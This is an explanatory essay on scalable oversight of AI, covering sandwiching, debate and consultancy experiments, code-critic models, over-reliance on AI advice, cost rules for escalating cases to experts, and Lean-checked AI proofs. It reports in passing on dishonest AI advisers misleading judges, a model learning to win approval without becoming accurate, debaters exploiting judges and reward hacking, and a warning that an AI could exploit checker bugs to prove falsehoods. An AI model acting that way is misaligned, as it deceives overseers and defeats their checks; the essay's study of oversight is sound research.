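An overseer who can't judge an answer alone can ask a second AI system for help. But that system may also be wrong, and the overseer may be no better at judging its advice than at judging the original answer. Researchers test whether such help works by using questions that experts have already answered but the overseer can't answer, and counting how often the overseer decides correctly.

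### Non-experts in charge of a model that knows more

Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment of this kind in 2021. She called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and the experts who later check the result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) explains it with Cotra's example of medical advice. People without medical training try to get a language model to give only sound advice, without asking a doctor or consulting the medical literature. Once these people are satisfied, doctors check the results. If the advice is bad, the researchers change the method and try again. The goal is a method reliable enough to use on questions that no expert can check.

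Bowman and colleagues ran the first test, in a simplified form. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and published answers replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a test covering many specialist subjects. Another answered questions from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues later used, and had five minutes for each story of about 5,000 words.

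| | Exam questions | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

These figures come from only four people per task, because the researchers left out the one person in each group who did far better unaided than the others. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which overseers rarely do in real work.

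On the reading questions, people could ask the model for a quotation and search the story for it. With the model's help, the average gap between their confidence and accuracy fell from 17 points to 7. On the exam questions, they had little to check the model's claims against, and the gap grew from 6 points to 12. Some accepted confidently worded false claims because they knew too little about the subject to object.

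Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people with little software expertise who ask a model to plan a program, and examines how close their supervision can come to an expert's.

### Half an hour with a search engine

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry, shows how well people do when they have time but lack knowledge. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields spent over 30 minutes per question on average, with unrestricted web access, and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Specialists with or pursuing a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% after adjusting for problems they identified in hindsight.

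The question writers tried to make web searches unhelpful, so half an hour should help more with ordinary work. Judging by the specialists' scores, some official answers may also be open to dispute, as in Humanity's Last Exam. Still, a few extra minutes would help an overseer very little with questions like these.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between people and a model. Online participants answered questions from GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA benchmark containing only questions that both specialist checkers had answered correctly and most non-specialists had got wrong. The participants averaged 38.3%, while GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 68.2%. They would have done better by copying the model's answers, but they would also have copied its mistakes on nearly a third of the questions.

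### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a person to supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and the person picks the winner. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a system trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth.

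In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with science-fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset. In an invented example of their procedure, the question is why the captain turns the ship back. Answer A is that the fuel is running out, and answer B is that she no longer trusts the navigator.

Two copies of a model receive the whole story. One has to defend answer A and the other answer B, regardless of which is right. The judge sees the question and both answers but can't read the story. Each debater writes an opening argument of up to 150 words without seeing the other's. Debater A quotes the captain's announcement to the crew that the tanks are nearly empty. Software marks the quotation as verified because its words exactly match the story. It would mark an altered quotation as unverified, and the judge's instructions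 are to trust only verified ones.

In the next round, each debater can read the opening arguments and reply. Debater B quotes a later scene in which the captain admits to the ship's doctor that the tanks are full and that she lied to avoid a mutiny. After a third round, the judge reads the arguments and gives a probability for each answer.

The software can only confirm that the quoted words appear in the story. Debater A's quotation was real but misleading, and the judge found out it was misleading because an opponent had read the same story and had a reason to mention the later scene.

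Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser defends an assigned answer while the judge asks questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, and the adviser never admits it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a similar position to this judge. But a real assistant should be right more often than the adviser, so consultancy is an easy baseline to beat.

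### Judges who could not read the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got the first clearly positive result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Most of their debaters were students from New York University's debate team, but they also tried GPT-4 as a debater. Khan and colleagues used only AI debaters. The table gives the share of questions that judges got right.

| Study and debaters | Judges | Debate | One adviser | No help |
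|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | People | 84% | 74% | About 50% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | About 50% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Debate made no difference to judges' accuracy when GPT-4 did the arguing, probably because it argued badly. It repeated quotations and rarely answered its opponent's points. It was also bad at deceiving judges, so they were right more often with a dishonest GPT-4 adviser (87%) than with an honest one (74%). Dishonest human advisers fooled judges 40% of the time.

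Michael and colleagues also measured whether the help was worth the judge's time. They scored each judge by the formula:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Before the time penalty, a judge scores 0 for being certain of the correct answer, −1 for giving it a 50% chance, and −3.3 for giving it a 10% chance. Judges averaged −0.89 with human debaters and −1.24 in consultancy, where they had a single human adviser. The consultancy average is worse than the −1 they would have scored by answering 50% at the start.

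Hurrying still caused mistakes in debates. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could answer the argument that had swayed them. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. The most common problem in consultancy, found in 52% of the mistakes, was that judges couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser.

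Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the models were, for example by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. More persuasive models made AI judges more accurate when two debaters argued, because the honest side benefited more, but less accurate when there was only one adviser. The reading model in Wen and colleagues' study, which learned to win approval without becoming more accurate, also argued without an opponent.

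### From a hidden story to real ignorance

The judges in these experiments didn't have the text, but they could have understood it, and a single quotation from it might settle the question. The layperson comparing two answers about heart drugs may need more than quotations. One debater might quote a prescribing guide that warns against combining the drugs in patients with poor kidney function, while the other quotes a trial that found no harm at ordinary doses. Both quotations could be genuine, and the layperson still wouldn't know which applied to this patient.

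Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only debates in which the debaters can show verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell which story was true.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with and without a text hidden from the judge. They used AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and GPQA, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when a text was hidden, and even then it didn't help the weakest judge. On text questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain, and the weakest judge did worse than alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged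 copies of itself.

Every judge did best by reading the text when there was one, so an overseer with a short, readable source should probably read it before asking anyone to argue about it.

Kenton and colleagues also let the model choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI. Judges who heard only the model tended to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the model, judges were better at catching its wrong answers but also more likely to doubt its right ones.

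This trade-off can leave overall accuracy unchanged or slightly worse. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right. Judges who hear only the model accept 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, which makes 4 false rejections and 16 false approvals. With an opponent, they accept 85% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, which makes 12 false rejections and 10 false approvals. Debate raises total mistakes from 20 to 22, but an overseer checking advice on heart drugs might still prefer it because it produces fewer false approvals.

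### Human judges outside their field

Two recent experiments tested people on real scientific claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 members of the public, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims about the disease, such as that cloth masks block less than surgical ones, before and after hearing from GPT-4o. The model acted as debater or adviser and could cite reference sources. Each task took about 11 minutes on average.

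In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each wrote at most 100 words per round for three rounds, so a whole debate takes two or three minutes to read.

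| | Before debate | After debate | Before one adviser | After one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but a single adviser didn't. In the reading experiments, even a single adviser had made judges more accurate, perhaps because the adviser could show them parts of the hidden story. Even with debate, these judges were much less accurate than Khan and colleagues' judges, who reached 88%.

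The 16-point gain in the newer experiment also needs some caution. About half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the subject, and the debate group's initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debates had taught that group nothing and only made its judges unsure enough to guess, its accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points. The consultancy group started at about 50%, so it couldn't have gained in this way. The percentages also imply that only about 92 people judged the debates, so their final accuracy isn't clearly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues wrote the claims themselves and had no specialists verify them, so the gold labels may contain errors.

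Confidence was a weaker guide to accuracy for Carro and colleagues' judges than in the reading experiments. When Khan and colleagues kept only judgments made with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and 94% of the judgments were right. Carro and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 85%, which left about 28%, and 75% of those were right. An overseer who escalated every case below that threshold would have escalated most of the work and still got a quarter of the rest wrong.

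Researchers have rarely tested debate with judges under time pressure. Kenton and colleagues report that Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested short debates between people on the QuALITY questions in 2022, with one or two turns each, and found no significant improvement. Bowman and colleagues based their five-minute limit partly on those experiments. Better debaters might change the result, but nobody has compared the same AI debates with and without a strict time limit, using both specialists and outsiders as judges.

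Replacing the human judge with a weaker model isn't reliably safe either. Carro and colleagues found that debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) as finding that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

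### Models that point out errors

A critic model reads an answer and lists possible errors, without having to defend an alternative. This suits work such as code, where the overseer may need to know which line to look at. An early test, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), asked people to find flaws in answers that others had written to mislead. They found the planted flaw 45% of the time with a model's critiques and 27% without.

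OpenAI then built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on code, as described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded their changes. They then rated critiques of the altered code, partly by whether each critique mentioned the planted bug. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train CriticGPT. Because the bugs were planted, the raters had a known answer to check critiques against and didn't have to find every fault themselves.

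CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, so they weren't especially rushed or unskilled. McAleese and colleagues mainly attribute the difference to how short the reviews were, but some reviewers also lacked knowledge that a task required, such as familiarity with a particular Python library.

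The critics also flagged nonexistent bugs and trivial ones, and CriticGPT did both much more often than human reviewers. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false alarms. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. Their critiques were more complete than those reviewers wrote alone and had fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's own.

Those reviewers were programmers, and someone who can't read code may not know which comments to delete. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a serious bug, and a critic flags 16 of the faulty programs and 20 of the 80 sound ones. A programmer who recognises three-quarters of the false alarms would reject 16 faulty programs and 5 sound ones. An overseer who believed every report would reject the same 16 faulty programs but 20 sound ones, and one who ignored every report would pass all 20 faulty programs. The overseer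 could do better by sending the 36 flagged programs to a programmer, who would have a specific claim to check in each.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, second reviewers who saw the critique judged the answer substantially worse than its rating in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without critiques did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic probably found real errors that people had missed, but the 24% covers only answers the critic had singled out, and some reviewers may have believed a critique that was wrong.

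### Does the help inform people or persuade them?

The main objection to AI assistance is that overseers may follow it because it sounds right. AI critics and debaters produce fluent, confident text, and fluency and confidence are themselves surface cues. If overseers approve an answer because of these cues, their approval adds no evidence beyond the AI's own opinion.

Rahman and colleagues' results with a single adviser support this worry. Judges ended up siding with the adviser about 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. When the adviser argued for a wrong answer, about half of the judges who had started with the correct one switched to it.

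People can also rely too much on AI that isn't trying to persuade them. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) asked people to look for visual defects in video games. When the AI missed a real defect, people who had its help were right 24.6% of the time, while people working alone were right 34.8% of the time.

In another part of their experiment, Xu and colleagues showed people a model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where the model was least confident. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model alone (37.7%). The gain was 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were right and 5.3 points where they were wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. Following a better-informed adviser is often sensible, but it doesn't provide the independent check that oversight is for.

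Supporters of debate reply that an opponent makes persuasion less dangerous. Among judges with mainstream views in Rahman and colleagues' study, a single adviser turned a correct judgment into a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for debate. Among sceptical judges, there was no clear difference between the two. So the reply is partly right, but it holds only if the honest debater can explain the error in terms the judge understands. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that some arguments may be too complex for a judge to follow on either side. In that case, the judge can at best answer "unsure".

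Another approach is to show people evidence without a verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with online raters who checked sentences from Gemini's answers. Unaided raters took about two and a half minutes per sentence, which is close to the pace of real rating work. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. They showed different raters different parts of its output.

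Raters who saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence relied on it too much. On the sentences where the AI was least confident, raters who saw only the search results and quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues also combined human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence, but the finding about evidence matters even when a person makes every decision.

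As raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and more leading kinds of assistance began to make them less accurate. A company that tests a rating tool on newcomers could therefore wrongly conclude that it helps experienced staff. The AI fact-checker also chose which quotations to show. It had no incentive to mislead, but a model that had learned to win approval could choose genuine quotations that supported the wrong answer.

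Giving people some of the missing knowledge may help them notice the AI's mistakes. In the game-testing experiment, people given both the AI's help and information about the defects were right 35.7% of the time when the AI had missed a defect, about as often as people working alone. The extra information didn't stop them from accepting the AI's false alarms, perhaps because the AI gave plausible explanations for defects that weren't there.

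The danger of persuasion should be greatest when debaters are trained on their human judges' decisions, but none of the debate experiments with human judges did this. Early results from training with AI judges are mixed. Carro and colleagues cite one experiment from 2026 in which debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback, and another in which accuracy in mathematics improved but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

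*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* treats each exchange between an overseer and an assistant as a check that can fail in two ways. The check can let a false claim through, or the person can carry it out wrongly. If the first happens 20% of the time and the second 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time and three independent checks at most 2.7% of the time. But an overseer who doesn't know that kidney function matters will probably make the same mistake in all three checks, so repeating them would help much less than this calculation suggests.

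## A cost rule for passing cases on, with a worked example

A layperson who has read a debate about two heart drugs may still not know whether they are safe together. The layperson can guess or pass the question to a pharmacist. The pharmacist will probably decide better, but the pharmacist's time costs money, and the person who asked has to wait. An overseer should therefore escalate a case when the expected loss from judging it now is greater than the expected loss after escalation plus the cost of passing it on:

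L(now) > L(expert) + k

To get an expected loss, multiply the harm each possible mistake would do by the chance of making it, and add up the results.

### What goes into the rule

Let p be the chance that the work is faulty, given everything the overseer can see. A false approval costs A and a false rejection costs R. Passing the work has an expected loss of p·A, and rejecting it has an expected loss of (1 − p)·R. An overseer who has to decide alone should choose the smaller:

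L(now) = min[p·A, (1 − p)·R]

Experts make mistakes too. If the expert passes a share a of faulty work and rejects a share b of sound work, then:

L(expert) = p·a·A + (1 − p)·b·R

The last term, k, covers the expert's time, the delay and the effort of handing the case over.

Suppose that approving a faulty answer about heart drugs does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, so A = 20 and R = 1. The rater puts the chance of a fault at 10%. Approving the answer has an expected loss of 2 and rejecting it 0.9, so a rater without help should reject it even though it is probably sound. A pharmacist who approves 5% of faulty answers and rejects 5% of sound ones has an expected loss of 0.145 (0.1 × 0.05 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 1). Asking the pharmacist is worthwhile if doing so adds an expected loss of less than 0.755, the difference between 0.9 and 0.145.

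Suppose the rater has the same 10% doubt about a film summary, where either mistake has a loss of 1. Approving the summary has an expected loss of 0.1, and an expert would reduce this to 0.05, so escalation is worthwhile only if its cost is below 0.05. A rule to escalate whenever the rater is less than 95% sure would send both the summary and the drug advice to an expert.

The costs should include the harm to everyone affected, not just to the overseer. A rater paid by the task loses income by stopping to write a handover note but doesn't suffer if a patient takes the wrong drugs.

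### From refusing a case to choosing who gets it

Computer scientists first worked out rules like this for machines. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied pattern-recognition systems that can refuse to classify an input. In the simplest case, a mistake costs 1 and a refusal costs a fixed amount c. A machine that is right with probability q has an expected cost of 1 − q if it answers, so it should answer only when q is at least 1 − c. If a refusal costs a tenth as much as a mistake, the machine should answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right. *Learning with Rejection* gives two examples of what a refusal might cost: further medical tests, or transferring a caller from an automated phone system to a person.

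A fixed penalty for refusing a case doesn't account for the possibility that the next decision-maker may be better at some cases than others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly*, in which a model considers the next decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses when learning which cases to pass on. They proved that this is equivalent to using a fixed penalty if the next decision-maker's loss is the same for every case.

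Their example is a model that detects skin cancer but is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its low confidence. For the same reason, a Kenyan moderator who half understands a Tanzanian post shouldn't escalate it to a Kenyan supervisor who understands it less. Madras and colleagues add that a model should pass on fewer cases about a group if the doctor's decisions are biased against that group.

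Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that, when all mistakes cost the same and asking is free, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. They also allow for a cost c(x) of asking about case x. The model should then defer when:

P(expert is right) − P(model is right) > c(x)

This is the escalation rule with A and R both set to 1. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) splits the penalty for deferring in much the same way, into a weight α on the expert's mistakes and a fixed amount β for asking.

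Mozannar and Sontag also explain why it can be a mistake to train the model first and compare its confidence with the expert's afterwards. They imagine a simple model that can separate two classes only with a straight line. The data contain a large group of cases that no straight line can separate, but that the expert always gets right, and a smaller group that a straight line would separate well. A model trained to fit both groups does badly on both. If it also learns during training which cases the expert will take, it can fit only the smaller group. Similarly, a company that sends every cardiology question to doctors should spend its raters' training time on other subjects.

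### 1,000 cases and 150 places with an expert

In this invented example, overseers judge 1,000 cases. They know the subject of 700 and get 10% of those wrong. The other 300 are on unfamiliar subjects, and the overseers get 40% of those wrong. Experts get 5% of either kind wrong but have time for only 150 cases. All mistakes count equally.

| Cases the experts take | Overseers' errors, familiar cases | Overseers' errors, unfamiliar cases | Experts' errors | Total |
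|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 × 10% = 70 | 300 × 40% = 120 | 0 | 190 |
| 150 at random | 595 × 10% = 59.5 | 255 × 40% = 102 | 150 × 5% = 7.5 | 169 |
| 150 unfamiliar cases | 700 × 10% = 70 | 150 × 40% = 60 | 150 × 5% = 7.5 | 137.5 |
| 150 of the 225 that overseers flag | 650 × 10% = 65 | 200 × 40% = 80 | 150 × 5% = 7.5 | 152.5 |

A random 150 cases include about 105 familiar and 45 unfamiliar ones, which leaves about 595 familiar and 255 unfamiliar cases for the overseers. In the last row, the overseers flag 150 unfamiliar cases and 75 familiar ones. Two-thirds of the flagged cases are unfamiliar, so a random 150 of them gives the experts about 100 unfamiliar cases and 50 familiar ones.

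An expert who takes an unfamiliar case lowers the chance of a mistake from 40% to 5%, which prevents 0.35 mistakes on average. On a familiar case, the expert prevents only 0.05. For the same amount of work, the experts therefore prevent 21 mistakes if they take cases at random, 37.5 if they rely on the overseers' flags and 52.5 if they take only unfamiliar cases.

### When the experts run out of time

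If passing a case on costs 0.02, the rule recommends escalating all 1,000 cases, because even a familiar one gains 0.05. The experts can take only 150, so the organisation has to raise the threshold. A threshold just above 0.05 excludes the familiar cases but leaves 300 unfamiliar ones. These all gain 0.35, so the threshold rises to 0.35 and the organisation has to choose 150 of them by lot. In a real queue the gains vary, and the threshold should rise until the number of cases above it matches the experts' capacity:

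L(now) − L(expert) > k + λ

Here λ is the extra gain required to pass a case on when expert places are scarce. In the example it is 0.33, since 0.02 + 0.33 = 0.35. It also measures the value of additional expert time. Each additional place prevents 0.35 mistakes until the experts can take all 300 unfamiliar cases, and only 0.05 after that.

If some cases take longer than others, the organisation should rank them by gain per minute. A case that gains 0.35 but takes 30 minutes should come after one that gains 0.10 and takes five minutes.

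A simpler method is to limit the share of cases that overseers may pass on. Mozannar and Sontag describe a similar approach for models, selective classification, which limits how often a model may decline to answer instead of setting a cost for declining. But if the limit is always 15%, overseers may escalate trivial cases in a quiet week and keep serious ones in a bad week. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on a related problem, controlling how the workload is distributed among experts.

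The organisation also has to decide what happens to the flagged cases that no expert takes. There are 75 in the example, and the total of 152.5 assumes that the overseers judge these themselves and make 22.5 mistakes (50 × 40% + 25 × 10%). If nobody judged them, the total would fall to 130, which looks better than the result of giving the experts only unfamiliar cases, but only because 75 cases would have no decision.

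Leaving a case undecided also does harm, because a sound article stays out of search results or a threat stays online. In the example, leaving the 75 cases undecided is better than letting the overseers guess only if each undecided case does, on average, less than 0.3 times the harm of a mistake (22.5 ÷ 75). The backlog also grows by 75 with every 1,000 new cases. Some undecided cases may be approved by default, as skipped Wikipedia pages once were.

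### Do overseers know when they are out of their depth?

The rule's weakest input is its estimate of how likely the overseer is to be wrong. In the example, the overseers flag half of the unfamiliar cases and about 11% of the familiar ones. If they flagged both kinds equally often, passing on the cases they flagged would be no better than choosing at random, and the total would be 169. The medical residents described earlier came close to this, asking for resources about as often when their diagnoses were right as when they were wrong.

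In the experiments on AI assistance described earlier, people's confidence was a better guide to their accuracy when they had verifiable quotations from a story than when they faced specialist exam questions or claims about unfamiliar science. This suggests that confidence is more reliable when people have something they can check. But none of the experiments tested the same people on similar tasks inside and outside their own fields, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from unfamiliarity.

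Overseers may also fail to flag the cases they are most likely to get wrong, such as a threat that a moderator mistakes for a joke. Suppose the overseers are wrong about 30% of the unfamiliar cases they flag and 50% of those they don't, which still averages 40%. The total then rises from 152.5 to 162.5, which removes most of the benefit over random selection.

Chow's rule has the same weakness. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer the best one when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. The paper concerns machine classifiers, but an organisation could treat its overseers similarly. If raters who report 90% confidence about medicine are right 70% of the time, the organisation should use 70% in the rule for medical questions.

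### Signals that don't depend on noticing

Software can compare the topic or language of a case with a record of what each overseer knows. This can catch a dialect that the moderator hasn't recognised as unfamiliar. Suppose the software flags 80% of the unfamiliar cases and 10% of the familiar ones, or 310 in all. If the experts take a random 150 of these, the total is about 148. If they first take the cases that the overseer also flagged, then fill the remaining places from the software's other flags, the total falls to about 142, assuming the software's flagging mistakes are unrelated to the overseers'. But a topic label can be too broad to help, as "Arabic" was at Meta, and someone has to keep the record up to date.

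Disagreement between overseers is more direct evidence of a mistake, because if two people must each say "pass" or "reject" and they disagree, one of them is wrong. Suppose a second overseer, who is as accurate as the first but makes unrelated mistakes, judges all 1,000 cases. The two will disagree on about 144 unfamiliar cases and 126 familiar ones. The first overseer is wrong in half of these, so sending 150 of them to experts prevents 67.5 mistakes and lowers the total to 122.5. Choosing cases this way prevents more mistakes than choosing them with perfect knowledge of which are unfamiliar, because it also finds mistakes on familiar subjects.

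That improvement requires 1,000 extra judgments, and the experts may find disputed cases harder too. It also depends on the overseers making different mistakes, and two people who learned the same wrong meaning of a phrase will make the same one.

Estimating an AI model's uncertainty about every case takes little effort. One method that Mozannar and Sontag mention, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a neural network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much its answers vary. But models can be confidently wrong, and Madras and colleagues cite work on how hard it is to train a model to detect gaps in its knowledge, particularly about rare cases. The model's uncertainty can also differ from the overseer's, since a question may be easy for the model but too hard for the overseer, in which case the model may be the better judge.

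Random audits are an inefficient way to find mistakes, but they can reveal some that none of the other signals would flag. In the example, suppose the experts know which cases are unfamiliar but use 30 of their 150 places for a random sample of the cases they would otherwise leave to the overseers. The total rises from 137.5 to about 145, but the organisation learns how often its overseers are wrong about cases that nobody escalated, which it needs to set the threshold. Thirty audits estimate this rate only to within about 13 percentage points, but 300 audits over ten such batches narrow that to about 4. The experts shouldn't see the overseer's verdict first, since it could influence their own.

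### Choosing between an expert and a database

*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the learning-to-defer method to several experts, each with a separate cost for each case. The same idea works for other places to send a case, such as a native speaker, an AI model or a mechanical check. For each option, the overseer adds the expected loss from mistakes to the cost of passing the case on, then chooses the option with the lowest total.

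For the heart-drug answer, suppose asking a pharmacist costs 0.5, half as much as wrongly rejecting a sound answer. Looking the drugs up in an interaction database costs 0.01, but the database misses 20% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones.

| Option | Expected loss from mistakes | Cost of passing on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the answer now | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 |
| Ask a pharmacist | 0.145 | 0.50 | 0.645 |
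| Use the database | 0.445 | 0.01 | 0.455 |

The database is less accurate than the pharmacist but so much cheaper that it is the better choice. If it missed 40% of faulty answers, perhaps because it didn't account for kidney function, its total would rise to 0.855 and the pharmacist would be the better choice.

### Sending a proof to a machine

Mathematical proofs are among the best cases for a mechanical check. People or AI systems can use the programming language Lean to write both a theorem and its proof as code. A program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions and from results it has already checked. Someone who can't follow the proof can still learn whether it proves the theorem as written in the code.

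On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on open mathematical problems. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate, but that almost no human appeared to have understood any of the results yet. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, found the paper impossible to read without AI.

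A month later, Aaronson was in the position of an unfamiliar overseer on a problem he had helped pose in 2009. A startup called Physical Superintelligence had used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on certain problems. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he hadn't yet understood the proof and no longer counted as an expert on his own conjecture. He believed the proof because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone through it. Four of them had already explained it in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), which presents the main ideas in four steps and accepts a weaker numerical result to make them clearer.

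Human reading is much less practical for the proof of the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic models proved it in November 2026 with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retraction, while several without one had. He also warned that past bugs in Lean had allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining problems to prove something false. Running a proof through a second, independently written checker would make such an exploit harder.

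People still have to judge whether the formal statement is the intended one. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean would reject any proof of this statement, but a true statement that isn't the intended one could have a valid proof.

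Buzzard also reports that 290 of OpenAI's theorems came with Lean code, but that in around 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. An overseer who assumed Lean had checked the main result because the paper came with Lean code would have been relying on a surface cue.

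Comparing the statements is usually quick for a mathematician who knows Lean and takes far less expert time than reading the proof. But the statement of one theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The mechanical part can also take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he needed access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

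The paper's written argument may not match the code even when the statement is right. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. This matters to a reader who wants to learn or reuse the argument, but it doesn't make the theorem false if the code states it correctly and Lean accepts the proof. Leonardo de Moura, a co-founder of the organisation that develops Lean, calls mistakes in stating problems serious in Cole's *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (2026), but is less worried about inconsistencies in how a proof is argued.

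Benjamin Friedman believes mathematical results that Lean has checked, but says in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that this is basically an appeal to authority. He is right, but overseers outside their field have to rely on some authority, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat Lean's check.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to replacing human readers with mechanical checks. They argue that mathematicians accept a theorem only after people have read, criticised and absorbed its proof, and that a flood of unreadable proofs uses up the attention this requires. Their argument is strongest for a journal editor deciding whether a paper deserves readers' time, because Lean can't check whether a proof contains a useful idea. An engineer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can rely on Lean once a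 specialist has confirmed that the code states the right theorem.

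## Experiments that divide judgments among crowds, experts and models

A rule for passing cases to another judge depends on an estimate of who is most likely to be right about each case. Researchers have built programs called routers to make this estimate. In most of their experiments, an AI model judges every case first, and the router picks the cases that a person should judge instead.

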